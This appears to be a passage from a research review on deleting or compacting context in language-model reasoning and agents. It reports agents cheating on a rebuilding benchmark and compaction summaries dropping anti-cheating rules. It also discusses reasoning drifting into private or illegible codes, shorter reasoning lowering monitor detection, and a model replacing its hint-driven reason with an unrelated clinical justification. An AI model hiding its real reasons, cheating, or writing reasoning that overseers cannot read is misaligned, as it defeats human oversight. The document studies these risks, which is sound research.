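- The transformer uses an idealised form of attention, a particular activation function, and position numbers that grow without limit. Li and Wang point out that the model therefore needs more bits as inputs get longer. Their own construction avoids this, but may need on the order of $T \times S$ tokens.
- It proves that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.
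- The model must write a complete description of everything that matters before the deletion. A summary in ordinary language has no such guarantee.

PENCIL can solve any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, using a context that grows polynomially with the input, while an append-only chain of polynomial length can solve only problems that take polynomial time. Most researchers believe the first class of problems is larger, but no one has proved it.

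Yang and colleagues trained small transformers of 11 and 25 million parameters with a 2,048-token context window. In SAT, the model decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula. QBF is a harder version in which the formula must hold for both values of some variables. In Einstein's puzzle, the model uses clues about five houses to work out who owns the fish. The table shows the longest context each method would need for the largest problems, and its accuracy in percent.

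| Problem | Longest context, append-only | Longest context, PENCIL | Accuracy, append-only | Accuracy, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50 | 100 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73 | 100 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 × 5 | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25 | 97 |

The append-only model's traces were far too long for its window, so it did little better than guessing. On problems small enough to fit, both methods were nearly perfect. The results therefore show that deletion helps when memory is scarce. In a separate test on small QBF problems with no limit on the window, PENCIL also learned with less attention compute.

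These models learned from traces that a search algorithm had written with every marker in place, so they never had to discover what was safe to delete. In reinforcement learning, that discovery is the difficult part. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) adds an external memory to PENCIL's rule, so the model can also store text outside the context and retrieve it later.

### How small can the chunks be?

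Aghajohari and colleagues also trained Delethink models with chunks of 4K and 2K tokens, carrying over half of each chunk and keeping the total budget at about 24K. The 4K run did only slightly worse than the main 8K run. The 2K run started at much lower accuracy and stayed behind the others, but it still improved on the initial model. Training can therefore partly make up for a carryover of only 1K tokens.

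Without training, the best chunk size depended on the model. For R1-Distill 1.5B, 4K chunks beat 8K chunks on both AIME tests and on LiveCodeBench. For the 7B and 14B versions, 8K was usually best or tied. With 2K chunks, the three models rarely came close to their scores with ordinary reasoning.

The main problem at 2K was that the models kept writing and almost never gave an answer, even with a budget of 128K tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that each reset makes the model seem to be near the start of its text, which favours continuing over concluding. The 1K carryover may also lose so much progress that the model keeps returning to similar points in the problem. Counting how often the models rederived the same result would help distinguish these explanations.

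In another test, Aghajohari and colleagues fixed the chunk size at 8K tokens and varied the carryover from 1K to 7K, keeping the total budget constant. Accuracy hardly changed for the R1-Distill models. Qwen3-30B did better with larger carryovers on both AIME tests and LiveCodeBench, but not on GPQA-Diamond, where traces are shorter. They attribute the difference between models to Qwen3's training with much longer contexts.

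Reasoning may need more than 1K tokens of memory. With a 1K carryover and an 8K chunk, the model can also see the 7K new tokens it writes before the next reset. When the chunks shrank to 4K, larger carryovers improved the 7B model's results on most tests and the 1.5B model's results on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. A flat curve could also mean that the models repeat whatever they lose with little extra computation.

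### Crosswords

Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task on which reasoning with resets would fail, and chose crosswords because the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. They tested GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B without further training. Reasoning with resets did about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7 × 7 puzzles and worse on 14 × 14 puzzles, although both models still solved some of the larger ones.

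The filled crossword grid probably fits in the carryover, although Aghajohari and colleagues suggest it may be too large. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells. Even at one token per letter, with separators, it would take up about a tenth of a 4,096-token carryover, and the clues stay in the prompt. Lists of candidate words would take more room, but the models probably failed mainly because they didn't copy out the grid before each reset. Reinforcement learning could teach them to do that, so crosswords would be a good test of whether training improves the carryover. Aghajohari and colleagues did not train on crosswords.

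### Are benchmarks a fair test of deletion?

Salle and colleagues studied what compaction removes in long agent tasks. Using one agent program, OpenCode, they varied the number of tokens allowed before compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 and compared five compaction methods. The tasks came from PaperBench (reproducing research papers), ProgramBench (rebuilding software from its documentation and a runnable copy) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model).

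The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and only twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to show whether the threshold matters.

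No method clearly beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work. The table gives PaperBench scores at the lowest threshold.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Own summary, plus a full copy of the context on disk | little change | 0.24 |
| Own summary, after removing old reasoning | 0.43 | no drop |
| Summary by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

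Each PaperBench score comes from only three papers with two runs each, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 lost anything important when they summarised their own work.

The summaries often omit rules from the original prompt. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the model is explicitly told to include constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that is left out once rarely returns.

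On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. A language model judged whether each rule was present, and a person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it. The missing rules did not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

In 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, 269 instructions still applied when compaction happened. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

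Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is saved on disk. An agent that forgets what it has built can read its own files, but it won't find a user's instruction not to touch the database there. The same criticism applies to the tests of trained summaries on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent can open the code or search for a document again. Good scores on these tests show that an agent can recover what it needs for the task, which is weaker evidence than showing that little is lost.

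The lost rules would have fitted easily into any summary, so a larger carryover would not necessarily preserve them. A simple remedy is for the environment to copy the user's messages word for word into each new context. Delethink and *InftyThink+* already do this with the original query, but an interactive agent would also need the later messages.

### Which tasks should suffer?

The theory and the measurements suggest checking, for any task, how much the model must remember at once and how easily it can recover what the environment deletes. The table applies these checks to several kinds of task. Most of the resulting predictions have not been tested directly.

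| Task | What has to survive | Expected harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Searching one branch at a time | The current path | Small, if the model writes the path down |
| Competition mathematics | A few intermediate results | Small, since the model can derive them again |
| Large crosswords | The filled grid | Moderate without training, perhaps small with it |
| Methods that store a large table | Most of the table | Large, once the table outgrows the carryover |
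| Coding with saved files | The goal and the next steps | Small for progress, larger for instructions |
| Comparing all parts of a very long input | Details from almost every line | Severe, unless the model can reread the input |

Some evidence supports the last row. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 used compaction on two tests with long inputs. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

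For mathematics, the harm depends on how many tokens a result takes to derive and how often the model needs it. If a lemma takes 3,000 tokens to prove and the model needs it in five chunks, proving it again in the last four takes 12,000 extra tokens. Restating it in 30 tokens at the end of each of the first four chunks takes 120. Failing to restate results should therefore do the most harm in long proofs with many such lemmas, even when every lemma would fit in the carryover.

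## Does written reasoning become more informative when it must carry the state?

In the append-only environment, a model sees the question at every step, so it can work out the answer from the question without relying on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether RLVR prevents this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its reasoning. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each token and checked how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and checked whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same conclusion with and without the question.

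Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't ensure that the reasoning matters.

### Removing the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, make the reasoning matter by design. The model reads a question $q$ and writes reasoning $c$ of limited length. The software then removes the question, and the same model has to predict the answer $a$ from the reasoning alone:

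$$p_\theta(c, a \mid q) = u_\theta(c \mid q)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid c).$$

In the ordinary setting, the last factor would be $\pi_\theta(a \mid q, c)$. The model is called Markovian because the answer depends on the question only through the reasoning. The general definition also covers longer sequences, in which the model repeatedly reads new input and rewrites its state, but the question-answering experiments have only one such step.

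The reward is

$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c'),$$

where $a$ is the correct answer, and $c'$ and $\pi'$ are the reasoning and predictions of a frozen copy of the original model. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.15, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, this gives partial credit to reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely.

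Training standardises these rewards within a group, as GRPO does. The frozen copy of the original model writes only one $c'$ per group, so its term is the same for every member and cancels when training subtracts the group average. In the published algorithm, the comparison with the original model therefore does not affect the update.

The reward also depends directly on the model's parameters, which adds a second term to the gradient:

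$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[ R_\theta \nabla \ln u_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) \big].$$

The first term trains the model to write more useful reasoning, and the second trains it to predict the answer from that reasoning. A KL penalty discourages reasoning that the original model would be unlikely to write.

### Accuracy and corrupted reasoning

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge and MMLU contain multiple-choice questions, and each addition problem has fifteen numbers. The last column comes from the corruption test described below.

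| Test | Reasoning limit (tokens) | Before training | Trained with the question visible | Trained with the question removed | Extra accuracy lost to corruption (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| Addition | 150 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |

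Removing the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a 13-point loss on MMLU. The large gains over the original model are less informative because that model probably had trouble with the format. It scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Without the extra gradient term, the model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, better than the full method, but only 81.0% on addition.

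For the corruption test, Viteri and colleagues altered both trained models' reasoning at five levels of severity. They deleted tokens, cut off the beginning or end, or replaced characters or digits at random. The last column of the table shows how many more points of accuracy the model without the question lost than the other did.

This difference partly follows from the design. If the corruption destroys all the reasoning, only one model still has the question to work from. But the difference was small on GSM8K and addition. On addition, replacing a fifth of the characters made about half of each model's correct answers wrong, so the model that could see the question also depended on its written steps. Removing the question makes the largest difference on tasks like ARC-Challenge, which a model can often answer with little reasoning.

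### Can another model use the reasoning?

A model that writes and reads its own text could develop a private code. To check, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. As training improved Llama's own predictions, the other models also assigned higher probability to the correct answers. GPT-2 is unlikely to decipher a sophisticated code, so its improvement is good evidence that the useful content was in ordinary language.

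This test is weaker evidence that the other models followed the steps. In one example from the paper, Llama adds the fifteen numbers one at a time and then writes "The answer is 761". A reader could ignore the sums and copy the last number. Deleting the stated answer first, as Yu and colleagues do, would make the test better.

The length limit doesn't prevent such copying, because the answers are much shorter than the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues instead rely on the model being unable to solve a hard problem while it reads the question, so that it needs the written steps. On an easy problem, it could find the answer first and write a justification afterwards. They acknowledge this, and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer.

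A softer approach keeps the question visible and rewards sufficiency. Yu and colleagues added their sufficiency score to the ordinary reward. Both sufficiency and causal importance rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the score still rose when Yu and colleagues deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring.

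### How this differs from a context reset

Delethink and *InftyThink+* delete earlier reasoning but keep the question, which changes what the text has to contain.

| | Answer from reasoning alone | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What the software deletes | The question, before the answer | Earlier reasoning, during the work |
| What the text must contain | Enough to determine the answer, including any necessary facts from the question | Results that the model cannot cheaply derive again |
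| What the text can leave out | How the model found the answer | Facts in the question and anything easy to rederive |

If a model is asked for the last digit of 7 to the power 100, the carryover "the last digits repeat as 7, 9, 3, 1" is enough to finish the problem after a reset, because the prompt still contains the exponent. If the question is removed, that carryover is useless because the exponent is gone, though "1" alone would be enough. A reset therefore pushes the model to record unfinished work, while removing the question pushes it to write something that determines the answer.

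After a reset, the model can also ignore the carried text and start again from the question, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the text was useful. Removing the question prevents this, but the model may then use some of its limited space to repeat the input. When Viteri and colleagues had Llama predict the next part of a Wikipedia article from a 50-token note, one note written after training was mostly a shortened copy of the input passage.

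In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) leave the question in the context but block the answer tokens from attending to it. The answer can still use the internal representations of the reasoning, which the model computed while it could see the question, so information can reach the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. Delethink prevents this by clearing the cache. Wang, Yao and colleagues report better accuracy and faithfulness than when they deleted the question, and warn that forcing the reasoning alone to determine the answer may produce text that simply reveals the answer.

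With Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, blocking attention to the question without further training lowered accuracy only from 86.2% to 84.4%, though the answer options stayed visible. It also more than doubled the model's overall faithfulness score. But that score includes tests such as replacing the reasoning with dots, and a model that can't attend to the question will naturally do worse on those.

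### Does a short carryover become harder to read?

No one seems to have tested whether people find carryover text harder to read after a model has trained with it. The closest evidence is the slightly higher rating that a language-model judge gave to *CompactionRL*'s summaries. But Li and colleagues had the judge score accuracy, so a summary full of private abbreviations could score well if the judge could decode them.

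*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* used 100 human readers to compare the interpretability of four kinds of reasoning text. One kind was summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but a language model wrote these summaries as supervised training data, and they never had to carry a model's work across a reset.

Reasoning that must carry the state may still be hard for people to read, since ordinary reasoning sometimes is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) shows that a model can be prompted to compress text into strings that models can use but people can't read. A tight limit on the carryover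 could reward such strings, since they fit more information into the same number of tokens.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on how far reasoning can drift from human language, whereas supervised training does limit it. The proof shows that drift is possible, not that it will happen. The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the highest achievable reward. But its measure of drift includes the answers, so a model that only became more certain of correct answers would count as having drifted.

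In one experiment, researchers trained three small models on GSM8K with either RLVR or supervised examples, then had other models, the readers, guess each answer from part of the reasoning. The readers did worse with RLVR reasoning than with supervised reasoning from Llama and Gemma, but about equally well with both kinds from Qwen, which already had much of the required skill before training. The readers did not see the question, so well-written reasoning that relied on facts in it would also score badly. That reliance would matter less after a reset, because the model can still see the question.

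Reasoning from separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma was also harder for the other runs to use than the supervised reasoning was. If carryovers drift in the same way, a model may read its own summaries better than anyone else can. The result of the summary-swap test in *InftyThink+* is consistent with this, though the test doesn't measure readability.

### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Short text can be easy to read and still leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models and measured how often the weak models reached the correct answer. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh for usefulness to the weak models, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second.

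GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. The comparison also involves different models, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tests that effect more directly by training three models to reason more briefly. It measures faithfulness by whether seeing the reasoning helps other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, which limits how well any explanation can predict their answers.

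The paper also measures how well a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell when a misleading hint changed the answer. When the hint was a user's opinion, the monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. With misleading hints in medical questions, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models at the tightest length target. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

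These results suggest that moderate pressure is fairly safe and that heavy compression can hide important influences. But rewards for correct answers don't necessarily cause heavy compression of carryovers, since *CompactionRL* made GLM-4.5-Air's summaries longer. The risk is probably greatest when a developer adds a strict length limit or penalty.

### Necessary text and honest text

Reasoning can be necessary for the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. One of the medical questions has dantrolene as the correct treatment but includes a hint that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B originally chose cyproheptadine and named the hint as its reason. After training with the tightest length target, it still chose cyproheptadine but gave a clinical argument instead.

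That argument could pass every test in Viteri and colleagues' design while omitting the actual reason for the answer. The answer follows from the text, corrupting the text could change the answer, and another model could read the text and reach the same conclusion. Removing the question forces the model to support its answer in writing, but the written support may not be what led the model to that answer.

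A full, honest record of an agent's work would include every failed attempt, but the agent may need only the current state and the next step. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that the best compactions for coding agents contained facts selected for the remaining work rather than a faithful account of the work so far. A person checking the agent's conduct might want the history that such a summary leaves out.

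Even a summary written only for future work has to be consistent as well as accurate. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary recorded an unresolved syntax error and then proposed finishing without further action. After reinforcement learning, the summary for the same task proposed checking the work first.

Summaries can also turn guesses into apparent facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that in 29 of 35 failed agent runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in a summary. Successful actions probably often follow summaries too, so this doesn't measure how much harm the summaries did. The paper proposes having a judge check each entry against the original history and delete unsupported entries before the agent sees them. This can't restore a fact that the summary left out.
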